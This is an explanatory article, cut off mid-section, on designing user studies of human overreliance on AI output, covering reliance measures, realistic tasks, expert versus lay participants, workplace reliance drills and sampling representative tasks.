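# Designing user studies of AI overreliance: realistic tasks, domain experts, and how many mistakes or mitigations to test

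## How a study of overreliance works

Overreliance on AI means accepting incorrect or incomplete output from an AI system. A doctor overrelies when she adopts a wrong diagnosis from a diagnostic assistant, and a programmer overrelies when he merges generated code with a security hole. Mistakes are hard to spot in the output of generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, because the wrong parts read as fluently as the right ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations invented by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

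Researchers run user studies to find out how often overreliance happens with a given product and whether a change to the product would help. They give participants a task along with AI output that is sometimes wrong, then score each participant's decision against a reference answer, the answer they take to be correct. Many studies also include a mitigation, a design feature meant to reduce overreliance, such as a warning or a forced pause. Some participants work with the mitigation and others work without it.

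Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran a study with all of these parts. Medical doctors each read descriptions of 30 synthetic patients and chose among four possible diagnoses for each one. The doctor first answered alone, then saw the assistant's diagnosis with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. After seeing the correct diagnosis, the doctor rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Instead of using a working model, the researchers drew the assistant's answers at random beforehand so that about 71% were correct, and they knew exactly which were wrong. In some conditions, they added a mitigation when a doctor's trust was high, either a list of reasons why the recommendation might be mistaken or a pause.

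Researchers can show participants fixed output, which is prepared in advance, or live output, which a model generates during the session. The errors in fixed output may be planted mistakes, which the researchers added on purpose, or natural mistakes, which an AI system made by itself.

### Reliance and trust

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust because people also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

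Trust and reliance are related. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. But a trust rating is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) lists earlier findings in which attitudes and behaviour did not match. In one, reliance rose as the task became more complex and uncertain, but trust stayed the same. In another, radiologists thought less of advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but followed it just as often.

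Researchers have to measure overreliance from participants' decisions, but a trust questionnaire may help to explain a result. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found self-reported ratings in 20 of them.

### Answering first, or seeing the output first

Srinivasan and Thomason used the sequential procedure, in which the participant answers alone, sees the AI output and may then revise. In the concurrent procedure, the participant sees the output from the start and answers once. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used the sequential procedure and 4 the concurrent one, with some using both.

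The sequential procedure is useful because it shows what the AI's output changed. If a participant ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI, her first answer shows whether she had reached it on her own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base their definition of reliance on access to this first answer. It also lets them calculate how well someone would do by combining her own information with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare participants with that benchmark. A concurrent study doesn't record a first answer. A separate group working without AI can partly replace it by showing how often people make the same mistake unaided, but only on average, not for a particular decision.

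The concurrent procedure is closer to how people use most generative products. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract has usually not written a summary first. Under this procedure, participants may start from the AI's answer and never form their own view, as can also happen with real products.

Asking people for a first answer changes their behaviour. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested 130 people on two well-known brain teasers, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, with five possible answers each. One group had no help and got 33% right. A second group could open prepared ChatGPT answers from the start and got 48.8% right. A third group could answer alone before the same help became available, and nearly everyone did. Their first attempts were 38.5% correct and their final answers 66.7%. They also opened about twice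 as many of the prepared prompts as the second group, 1.33 per person compared with 0.63.

The groups were small, with around 40 people in each assisted condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between those two conditions runs from about 2 to 34 percentage points. The direction is still plausible, because researchers already class the request for a first answer as a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The standard measuring procedure therefore includes a mitigation. If a product shows its output immediately, but the study asks participants for their own answer first, the team is testing a somewhat different product.

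It is less clear whether they would then see too little overreliance or too much. In Hussein Keke and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was always right, so a greater readiness to consult it could only help. If some of its answers had been wrong, the same readiness might have led more people to accept them, or the first attempt might have made people more wary.

### The measures

Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a 2025 slide deck, writes overreliance as the probability that a person agrees with the AI given that the AI is wrong, and underreliance as the probability that she disagrees given that it is correct. As counts, and with the measure that the sequential procedure adds:

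- overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown
- underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs shown
- switch rate = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Suppose a participant sees 20 outputs, 15 correct and 5 wrong. She accepts 4 of the 5 wrong outputs, so her overreliance is 80%. She rejects 1 of the 15 correct ones, so her underreliance is about 7%. With only five wrong outputs, a different decision on one of them would change her overreliance by 20 percentage points.

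Suppose every task has two options, so rejecting one answer means choosing the other. She then gets 15 of 20 right, or 75%. If she would have gotten 65% alone, the assistant would look successful if judged by accuracy, even though she accepted four of its five mistakes. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of the 22.

If the researchers collected her first answers, they can count her decisions in more detail. The table sorts her 20 decisions along the lines that Raees and Papangelis set out.

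| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Decisions | Counting every output | Counting only initial disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | correct | right | 10 | appropriate reliance | left out |
| wrong | correct | right | 4 | appropriate reliance | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | correct | wrong | 1 | underreliance | underreliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | overreliance | overreliance |
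| right | wrong | right | 1 | appropriate reliance | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | overreliance | left out |

Her first answer differed from the AI's in 8 cases and she switched in 6, a switch rate of 75%. Researchers disagree about how to treat the two cases in the last row, where she had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer. Srinivasan and Thomason exclude such cases and count only wrong outputs that the participant at first disagreed with. By that rule her overreliance is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and her underreliance is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix also has 2 on top but divides by all 8 disagreements, including those where the AI was correct, and gives 25%.

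So the same 20 decisions yield an overreliance of 80%, 67% or 25%, and comparing percentages from two studies requires checking what each team divided by. The first version measures how many of the wrong outputs end up in the user's work, which is what a product team usually wants to know. The second isolates the AI's influence and requires the sequential procedure. The third is hard to recommend because it falls when the AI is correct more often, even if people treat its mistakes exactly as before.

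### Why the correct outputs matter

If a warning alarms the participant so much that she rejects all 20 outputs, her overreliance drops to zero. In a study that showed only wrong outputs, the warning would look perfect. Here 15 of the outputs are correct, so her underreliance is 100%, and she now gets 5 of 20 right in the two-option task.

Experiments have found milder forms of this trade-off. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which people saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, overreliance fell in some cases without the rise in underreliance. This difference between the two designs would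 not have been visible if the AI's recommendations had all been wrong. Even so, only 8 of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported underreliance, while 13 reported overreliance. Ten used a related measure, whether people who start out wrong switch to correct advice.

How often an AI is correct also affects when it is sensible to accept its answers. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, she has chosen well. But if that answer is wrong, her choice still counts as overreliance under the usual definition, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded. Their strategy-graded alternative would be based on whether the AI was likely to do better than the person.

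Liao expresses the same idea mathematically. Let Pm be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, Ph her estimate of the chance that she is right herself, R the reward for a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of relying on the model is PmR − (1 − Pm)L, and that of relying on herself is PhR − (1 − Ph)L. The difference is (Pm − Ph)(R + L), which is positive whenever she thinks the model is more likely to be right than she is. In the example, the participant is right 65% of the time alone and the AI is right 75% of the time. If she has to pick one policy for all 20 cases, she does better by accepting every AI answer, which gives her an overreliance score of 100%.

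To beat both policies, participants must tell wrong outputs from correct ones case by case. They need some way to check, such as their own knowledge, a source document or time to look something up. If they have none of these, a high overreliance score is weak evidence that they were careless.

### Scoring generated text

Most of these measures come from research on systems that give one answer out of a few, such as "approve the loan". Reliance is still easy enough to measure when the answer is a number. If a person estimates 100, the AI's estimate is 200 and she settles on 150, she has moved halfway, and researchers record a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Reliance on a page of generated text is harder to measure. The page may contain nine sound claims and one false one, or every claim may be true but the most important one missing. The user may paste the whole page, keep a paragraph and rewrite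 the rest, or take only an idea from it, and Liao concludes that accept-or-reject no longer describes what people do.

Ibrahim and colleagues name three features of language models that stop the older measures from working. First, people use the models in conversation, so influence builds up over many turns and there is no single moment of decision. Second, the output is complex, so a person can trust one part and doubt another. Third, people use the same system for every kind of task, including personal advice, which has no reference answer.

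One workable approach is to break the text into claims and count the errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 participants use a chatbot to summarise a 700-word scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include specific errors, 11 for the article and 20 for the trip. One error in the article task was that sneezing flushed out "cells" rather than "particulates". The overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. This method works on long text, allows for editing and lets people talk to the chatbot freely.

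Counting the errors that participants carry over also has gaps. A participant who writes a very short summary will carry over few errors, even if she checked very little. One who discards all of the chatbot's text gets the best possible score, zero, and the study does not measure underreliance because the researchers did not count the correct claims that people discarded. Measuring omissions would require another reference answer, a list of what a complete text must contain. A participant would then lose a point for accepting a summary of a patient's file that leaves out the drug allergy.

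Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling and copying, because the finished text does not show whether a person considered a false claim and believed it or pasted it unread. In the trip task, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. These are correlations, but they suggest where a mitigation might help.

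A study can measure how much AI text people reuse without measuring overreliance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 participants to write about an O. Henry short story, showing an AI suggestion for some of the tasks, and computed how closely each response resembled the suggestion in wording, meaning and tone. They sensibly compared the unaided responses with the same suggestion too, because responses about the same story will overlap anyway. But they had checked the suggestions and removed anything misleading, so participants who borrowed heavily were borrowing good text and did not overrely by the definition used here.

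For tasks with no reference answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining overreliance as relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal, whether that goal was correct information or a satisfactory piece of writing. They also recommend recording whether people open the sources and ask follow-up questions, and how confident they are at the end. This definition suits personal advice and creative work, where "wrong" has no fixed meaning. But it is less precise, because a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, and many outcomes arrive long after the session is over. For a product whose output people can check against facts, counting errors is still more reliable.

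### What researchers have tested so far

Raees and Papangelis published their review in April 2026. They started with 729 search results going back to 2018 and kept the 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025. The studies were a respectable size, averaging about 309 participants, but 20 of them used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. The other 2 used people who worked in the field or used such AI systems. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to what the participants knew about. The tasks included sorting hotel reviews, identifying birds, solving mazes, approving loans and prescribing drugs. Seven studies simulated the AI.

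These limitations don't make the studies wrong, and about half of the teams acknowledged the problem of lay participants and ill-fitting tasks. The review covers only two databases, and the first author did the coding. But it included only studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, so these teams took care over measurement. They mostly measured how lay people accept or reject one-word answers in tasks they would not normally do. Raees and Papangelis list generative output among the gaps, because it often has no fixed correct answer.

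Anyone planning a study for a generative product therefore has to make three decisions before any of the percentages above mean much. The first is whether to use a representative task, which matches the product's real use in content, difficulty, stakes and means of checking, or a simplified one, which is easier to run and score. The second is whether to recruit domain experts, such as physicians or credit analysts, who may catch errors that lay participants cannot notice. Whoever the participants are, someone who knows the field has to write the reference answers. The third is how many different mistakes and mitigations to test in one study, since each addition leaves fewer participants for each and may change how they respond to whatever comes next.

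## Three views on how realistic a study must be

Researchers disagree about how closely a study of overreliance must resemble real use. Some prefer simplified tasks and hundreds of lay participants, because this makes it easier to tell what caused a result. Others want the product's real users doing the tasks they use it for, because people may treat AI output differently when the work is their own. A more recent proposal is to replace study sessions with tests at unpredictable moments during people's normal work.

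### Simplified tasks and many lay participants

Simplified tasks usually have a clear reference answer. If participants identify birds in photographs, an expert can determine the right answers before the study. But when the task is to write a business plan or choose a treatment in a complicated case, there is often no answer that everyone would accept.

Simplified tasks also make it easier to recruit large samples, because lay people can do them. Suppose people accept a certain mistake 40% of the time, and a team hopes a warning will reduce this to 30%. If each participant sees the mistake once, the team needs about 356 people with the warning and 356 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It can recruit that many lay people online, but few teams could recruit 700 cardiologists.

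The last advantage is control. With fixed output and random assignment, both groups see the same cases and the same mistakes, and only the warning differs. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference. A team that compares users of a real product before and after an update can't separate the warning's effect from that of everything else that changed.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) give a deeper argument for control in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They say that researchers may call a decision an error only if the participant had enough information to work out the best decision. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded measure is based on the same idea. Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of rain hasn't made a mistake just because it stays dry.

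Participants therefore need to know the whole decision problem: what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the AI's output relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score each combination of choice and outcome. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns her $0.50 if the flight is on time and costs her $1 if it is late. Not booking costs her $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns her $0.80 if it is late. If p is the chance of a delay, her expected earnings are:

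- booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p
- not booking: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

Booking is the better choice only when the chance of delay, p, is below 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36%. At a 40% chance of delay she should decline, even though the flight will probably be on time. If both kinds of error carried the same penalty, the threshold would be 50% and she should book. Participants who don't know the scoring rule have to guess the penalties, and their guesses will differ.

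Hullman and colleagues then imagine a study of overreliance on the same task, in which 500 people each decide on 20 flights with help from a model that is right 80% of the time. Half also see an explanation of each prediction, and they follow wrong predictions more often. The imagined researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But they never told participants how often flights in the study were late, and the confidence figure on the screen didn't give the chance that each prediction was right, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't have found the best choice. The explanations did change behaviour, but the researchers can't say that participants decided badly.

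Real studies often have this problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, and all 39 teams drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. Some teams told participants how accurate the model was on other data, then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. Researchers who plant mistakes can easily do the same. If they tell participants that an assistant is 95% accurate and then make a quarter of its answers wrong, participants who accept those answers are responding reasonably to false information.

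The argument doesn't strictly require simplified tasks or lay participants. Hullman and colleagues suggest that when participants have relevant knowledge, researchers can collect their answers before showing the AI's and treat the task as a choice between the two answers. But the standard is much easier to meet when a task has two options, known odds and a simple payment rule. For a page of generated text, researchers would have to tell participants how often the AI errs, how much harm a missed error does and how much their time is worth.

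### Online participants who may use AI themselves

Lay participants usually come from platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do short tasks for small payments and little depends on their answers. A traveller may study a flight closely because she has to reach an important event. Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment can't easily reproduce such a motive, and they call any generalisation from the experiment to the real world "a leap of faith".

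Long sessions can also tire participants. In a 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues noted that participants commonly work through as many as 50 tasks in a row, and asked whether they become complacent and overrely more towards the end. In experiments for Zhang's thesis, lay users doing simple tasks overrelied more after repeated interactions with the AI, and also on harder decisions. A long series of tasks may therefore cause some of the overreliance it measures. Researchers can reduce this effect by recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer tasks, which is cheap online.

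Online participants may also have a chatbot answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and tab switches, and looked for answers probably written with AI. Without any countermeasure, the share suspected of using AI was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. All participants had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good record offered little protection. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

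Other reports also suggest that the problem is common. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers produced by AI. The true share may be higher, because the figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who may be better at noticing. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study on Prolific that had no protection against bots and received an "alarming rate" of answers that seemed to come from them.

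These findings concern written survey answers. People have less reason to open a chatbot when they only have to click "accept" or "reject", but many studies of generative products ask for written work. There, a participant may paste the material into a second chatbot, which points out the planted mistake. The study then counts her as a careful user even though she checked nothing herself. If she also used the second chatbot for her first answer, her switch rate measures how often one AI system's answer replaced another's.

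Asking participants not to use AI may be the easiest way to prevent its use. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such a request could also give people the idea of using AI. Attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, are weak protection because language models can pass them. Disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of answers on MTurk. Xu and Malkin recommend clear instructions, keystroke records and open-ended attention checks. They collected their data before browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages themselves, were widely available. When they later tried three such agents on a survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to take part.

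Paying participants for good decisions can give them a stake in the task, but Hullman and colleagues explain that it motivates them little if they can expect to earn almost as much without looking at the AI output. They recommend simulating an ideal participant before the study to find how much more that participant would earn by using the output. Their argument doesn't address the fact that paying for accuracy also rewards anyone who secretly consults a better AI system.

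Supervised sessions avoid this. In an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers, Xu and Malkin didn't see the visits to other websites that were frequent in online sessions. A supervisor can also make sure that participants use only the assistant under test. But supervision takes staff time and limits the number of participants, so the team loses part of the advantage of lay participants, who are cheap to recruit in large numbers. Supervision makes most sense for studies with written output, where outside AI can distort the results most.

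### The product's own tasks and real users

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three levels of evaluation that researchers still use when they argue about realism. They were writing about explanations of a model's decisions, but the levels also fit studies of reliance.

| Level | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | domain experts | the real task |
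| Human-grounded | lay people | a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one |
| Functionally grounded | none | a formal measure that stands in for human judgement |

For a tool that summarises patient files, an application-grounded study would have physicians use the summaries to make treatment decisions. In a human-grounded study, lay people might compare short plain-language summaries with their sources. In a functionally grounded study, a program might count the claims in each summary that the file doesn't support. This can't measure overreliance, because no one is using the summaries, but it can show which mistakes the product makes and how often. The scheme leaves out the common case of products whose real users are lay people, such as travel planners. A study with real tasks and real users therefore doesn't always need experts.

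People who favour realistic studies argue that overreliance depends on details that simplified tasks leave out. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* is a guide for teams whose products draw their answers from a reliable source, such as a database or web search. It lists three risk factors to assess: the mistakes the product makes, the harm if users accept them, and the characteristics of the users. In the guide's example, a product leaves information out of business documents, and its users are new to their jobs and know little about AI. An experiment in which students identify birds would give this team very little evidence about whether those users will notice a missing figure.

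How people check AI output also affects how realistic a study must be. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk about Microsoft's internal research, Vorvoreanu (2024) reported that people are generally not inclined to verify AI output and that many find it difficult. She suggested that research-style citations may even discourage checking because they make the answer look rigorous. A simplified task can hide this problem. If researchers give participants an answer with its source and ask whether the answer is correct, checking becomes the whole task. Someone who would never open the source at work may read it carefully in the study, so the study will underestimate overreliance.

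*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) presents lessons from Microsoft's work on overreliance. Its framework includes three design goals, derived from barriers to appropriate reliance seen in several studies: giving users a realistic picture of the system, signaling when they should verify its output, and making verification easy. The report also offers user researchers tips on identifying overreliance and assessing mitigations. Its central advice on research is that teams must test mitigations with users, because mitigations can backfire.

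Microsoft's framework gives examples of how this happens. Explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and people may trust an answer more just because it lists sources. The framework recommends usability tests that record accuracy, time on task and satisfaction, but it does not specify how many mistakes or mitigations to test. Passi and colleagues add that the right test depends on the system, the design goals and the users' needs. A warning that works in one product may therefore fail in another, which is the best reason to test the actual product rather than rely on published results.

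In its advice on designing with AI, Microsoft warns that an early prototype with perfect output will get an overly optimistic response, and tells teams to build in realistic flaws. A study can therefore include planted mistakes and still be realistic, as long as they resemble the mistakes the product makes.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a position paper on clinical AI, makes the more radical argument that researchers have paid too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. A study that tries to improve these measures can miss ways in which the AI fails to benefit patients, and also ways in which clinicians use it well. For instance, a physician might reject a tool's diagnosis but use its list of findings to decide on the next test. A score based on acceptance would record only the rejection. This is a reason to observe more than reliance, but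 a team still needs the reliance score to know whether people catch mistakes.

The objection to realistic studies is that they cost a lot and often can't support firm conclusions. Experts are scarce and expensive, so samples are small. Real tasks may lack a reference answer. If the team uses live output, each participant sees different text with different natural mistakes, and a good product may make hardly any. With a 5% error rate, participants who complete 20 tasks will see one mistake on average, and about 36% of them will see none, so the study may not show whether a warning helped.

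Researchers can regain some experimental control while keeping the real task. For example, they can summarise a real patient file, include a known mistake, and give every physician the same summary. They can also use small studies to learn how mistakes go unnoticed and larger ones to estimate how often. Zhang's thesis combined methods in roughly this way, with simple decision tasks for lay users and more qualitative studies with experts on aviation diversions, where a flight has to land at a different airport. Hullman and colleagues also allow for combining methods. A researcher can first ask practitioners how they weigh different outcomes, then build those weights into the scoring rule of a controlled experiment. They insist only that researchers shouldn't conclude that people decided badly from a study that merely describes behaviour.

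### Tests during actual work

Even when the tasks are authentic, participants know they are being observed. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing employees on the job. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI output that an employee is using and checks whether the employee catches it. The closest existing practice is the phishing simulation, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues argue that insurers, business partners and regulators could give organisations reasons to run drills. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers to take people's tendency to overrely into account when designing high-risk systems.

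Their main example is a hypothetical tool that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. The drill would work like this:

1. The organisation chooses the workflow and the mistake. Accuracy matters more than speed in medical emails, so it plants a small error that could affect a patient's health. Where speed matters too, managers must decide how bad an answer has to be before its speed no longer makes up for it.
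2. It assesses the risk and decides whether it can end the drill before anyone comes to harm.
3. It inserts the mistake without notice, for example in one of every thousand drafts. An investigator can edit the text by hand or instruct the model to mislead. With such an instruction, GPT-4o mini attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition, although it usually got the question right otherwise.
4. It watches what the doctor does. She passes if she reports the error and fails if she tries to send the email. The system blocks the message, and an earlier version of the paper by Hunter and colleagues adds that it could alert her at that moment.
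5. It checks for any harm and debriefs her. If she failed, she first gets a simple warning, and a training course only if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the organisation may need to change the workflow or even remove the AI.

Hunter and colleagues define overreliance more narrowly than most researchers do. They say a person overrelies when she tries to follow AI advice on a problem she would solve better on her own. The planted mistake must therefore be one she would normally avoid. Otherwise, a failed drill may only show that the question was hard.

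The obvious objection to drills is safety, since they deliberately give false information to people doing real work. Hunter and colleagues reply that organisations should make drills less realistic as the risk rises. Managers can schedule drills away from emergencies, and doctors can have the right to suspend them. Hunter and colleagues would move drills to a separate training environment where decisions are rushed or irreversible, and would never run one in live nuclear command and control. These precautions are convincing for emails that the system can hold back, but weaker for spoken advice or bedside decisions, because no software can intervene before the person acts.

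Consent is harder to settle, because a drill loses much of its value if employees know when it will happen. Hunter and colleagues address consent only indirectly in their replies. They want investigators to explain to reluctant staff how drills support a culture of safety, and to debrief people afterwards. An organisation could go further and ask employees to agree in advance to drills at unannounced times. It should also tell them whether failures can affect their careers, since researchers in an ordinary study would normally keep individual results from an employer.

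Drills may also damage morale. Employees could become anxious about being tricked at any moment or start to reject good output. Some might switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend watching for effects on mental health and using the debriefing to explain that employees should neither trust AI output blindly nor reject all of it. The gradual response to failure should also help. They have proposed the method but not tested it, so it is unknown whether these measures are enough.

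Drills must be rare to stay safe and believable, which limits what they can measure. If a doctor handles 50 AI drafts a day, planting one mistake per thousand drafts gives her a drill about every 20 working days. A hospital with 100 such doctors would run about five drills a day, enough to estimate within a few months how often its doctors miss planted mistakes, but not enough to judge any one doctor fairly. Drills also don't measure underreliance unless the organisation records how often people reject correct drafts.

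Hunter and colleagues suggest testing the drills in a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another with AI answers prepared in advance. A third would get the same answers plus one or two drills with feedback. Because the task is simplified, a good result would not show whether drills help doctors on a busy ward.

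### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that researchers can investigate:

- **Do findings from simplified tasks carry over to real ones?** Large online experiments are useful to a product team only if they do, at least for the choice between two designs.
- **Do experts rely on AI differently from lay people?** If they don't, a team can save its few experts for writing reference answers and judging how serious a mistake is.
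- **How many mistakes should one study include?** Experimenters want many, to get more data from each participant, while Hunter and colleagues would plant them so rarely that people don't come to expect them.
- **How many mitigations should one study test?** Testing one at a time shows what each does, but a real product may combine a disclaimer, source links and a confirmation step on the same screen.

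## Choosing representative tasks for a generative AI product

A team that wants realistic tasks has to pick a few from everything people do with its product. Take an invented example. A bank has an assistant that summarises company accounts for its credit analysts, who judge whether a company can repay a loan. The analysts use it in at least ten ways, but a study session may have time for only four. The team can choose them in five steps:

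1. List what people really do with the product.
2. Sort the uses by how often they occur, how much a missed mistake would cost, which mistakes are likely and how hard those are to notice.
3. Sample common uses and rare, costly ones separately.
4. Write the tasks.
5. Pilot them with a few people.

### Why situations need sampling too

This procedure draws on an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued in the 1940s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He called this representative design. Its basic rule, according to Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), is that researchers may generalise only to what they have sampled. Hammond's example is research on how well people judge each other's character. Psychologists would recruit up to several hundred people as judges, but often had them all judge the same person. They learned a lot about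 reactions to that person but little about how well people judge others in general.

A study of overreliance can go wrong in the same way if it tests only one summary. If 300 analysts read that summary and 40% miss its mistake, the team has a fairly precise figure for that summary, but 10% or 80% of them might miss the mistake in another.

Brunswik went to the opposite extreme in a 1944 study, which Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. For four weeks an experimenter followed one student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations.

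Hammond reports two objections from experimental psychologists. Some said that nobody can sample situations, or at least not easily. He replied that recordings were making it easier, since researchers could replay real radar images to weather forecasters. Sampling is easier still for a generative product, because its logs already contain thousands of real requests. Others said that they only wanted to test a hypothesis, not generalise beyond the experiment. Hammond saw no way to settle this and asked only that authors make their position clear. The second objection is a fair defence of some laboratory research, but it doesn't help a product team, which needs to know what its users will do.

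Brunswik also disliked experiments that vary each feature independently. Dhami and colleagues explain that this can produce combinations of features that never occur in real life and remove links between features that do exist. Suppose the bank's assistant makes more mistakes with badly scanned accounts, and experienced analysts have learned to check those more closely. If researchers put equal numbers of mistakes into clean and badly scanned accounts, this habit no longer helps the analysts catch mistakes, and they look worse than they are.

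### Listing the uses

Logs record what people ask for and how often, but not what they do with the answer. An analyst who asks for a company's net debt may be curious, or she may be about to copy the figure into a loan decision. Interviews can help the team learn how people use the answers. Support requests and complaints show which uses have already caused trouble, but they are a poor guide to overreliance because people complain about the mistakes they noticed. The team should also look for mistakes that were found only later, for instance when a senior colleague reviewed a loan file.

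*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a similar mix of sources, including complaint files, current users, and the staff who train customers or sell to them. It also suggests watching people use an existing product at their normal workplace and asking why they do what they do. If a product has no logs yet, the team can watch people use its predecessor or a competing product instead.

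The guidance then breaks each use into steps. For a blood glucose meter, the steps run from inserting the test strip to reading the result, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. The last step is easy to forget when the product is a chatbot. When an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise accounts, the analyst's own task is to use the summary to make a decision. A study task should include that decision, because that is where a mistake causes harm.

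### Sorting the uses by risk

For this step, the team can turn the three risk factors in Microsoft's overreliance framework into questions about each use.

The team asks which kinds of mistakes the AI makes, how often, and how hard they are to notice. An answer may be wrong or incomplete, or correct but miss what the user wanted to know. The framework suggests finding out through systematic measurement, user feedback and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. A low error rate is only partly reassuring, since people may find rare mistakes harder to detect.

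To judge the impact of overreliance, the team asks what would happen if a user accepted the mistake, and how this differs between uses. Overreliance is more likely when tasks are difficult and does more damage when the stakes are high. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow. People are more likely to overrely if they know little about AI, lack expertise in the field, are new to the task or trust AI a great deal. The team can learn about its own users from surveys and existing research.

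The framework has no formula for combining these answers. A rough one is to multiply the number of uses by the share of outputs with a mistake, the share of those mistakes that users miss, and the cost of each missed mistake. Suppose the analysts request 1,000 first-look summaries a month, 5% contain a serious mistake, and the analysts miss 30% of these, or 15 mistakes. They also ask the assistant 100 times a month whether a borrower is keeping to its covenants, the financial conditions in a loan agreement. If 5% of those answers are wrong and the analysts miss half, they miss 2.5 mistakes. But if a missed covenant breach costs the bank 20 times as much as a missed mistake in a summary, the mistakes missed in covenant checks cost more than three times as much in total as those missed in summaries.

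The share of mistakes that users miss is the formula's weak point, because the team is running the study to find it out. FDA is stricter, holding that the probability of a user's error is so hard to determine that manufacturers should go mainly by the severity of the harm. A team can reasonably rank its everyday uses with the rough formula and its rare ones by severity alone, since its guesses about probability are weakest for rare uses.

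### Drawing the sample

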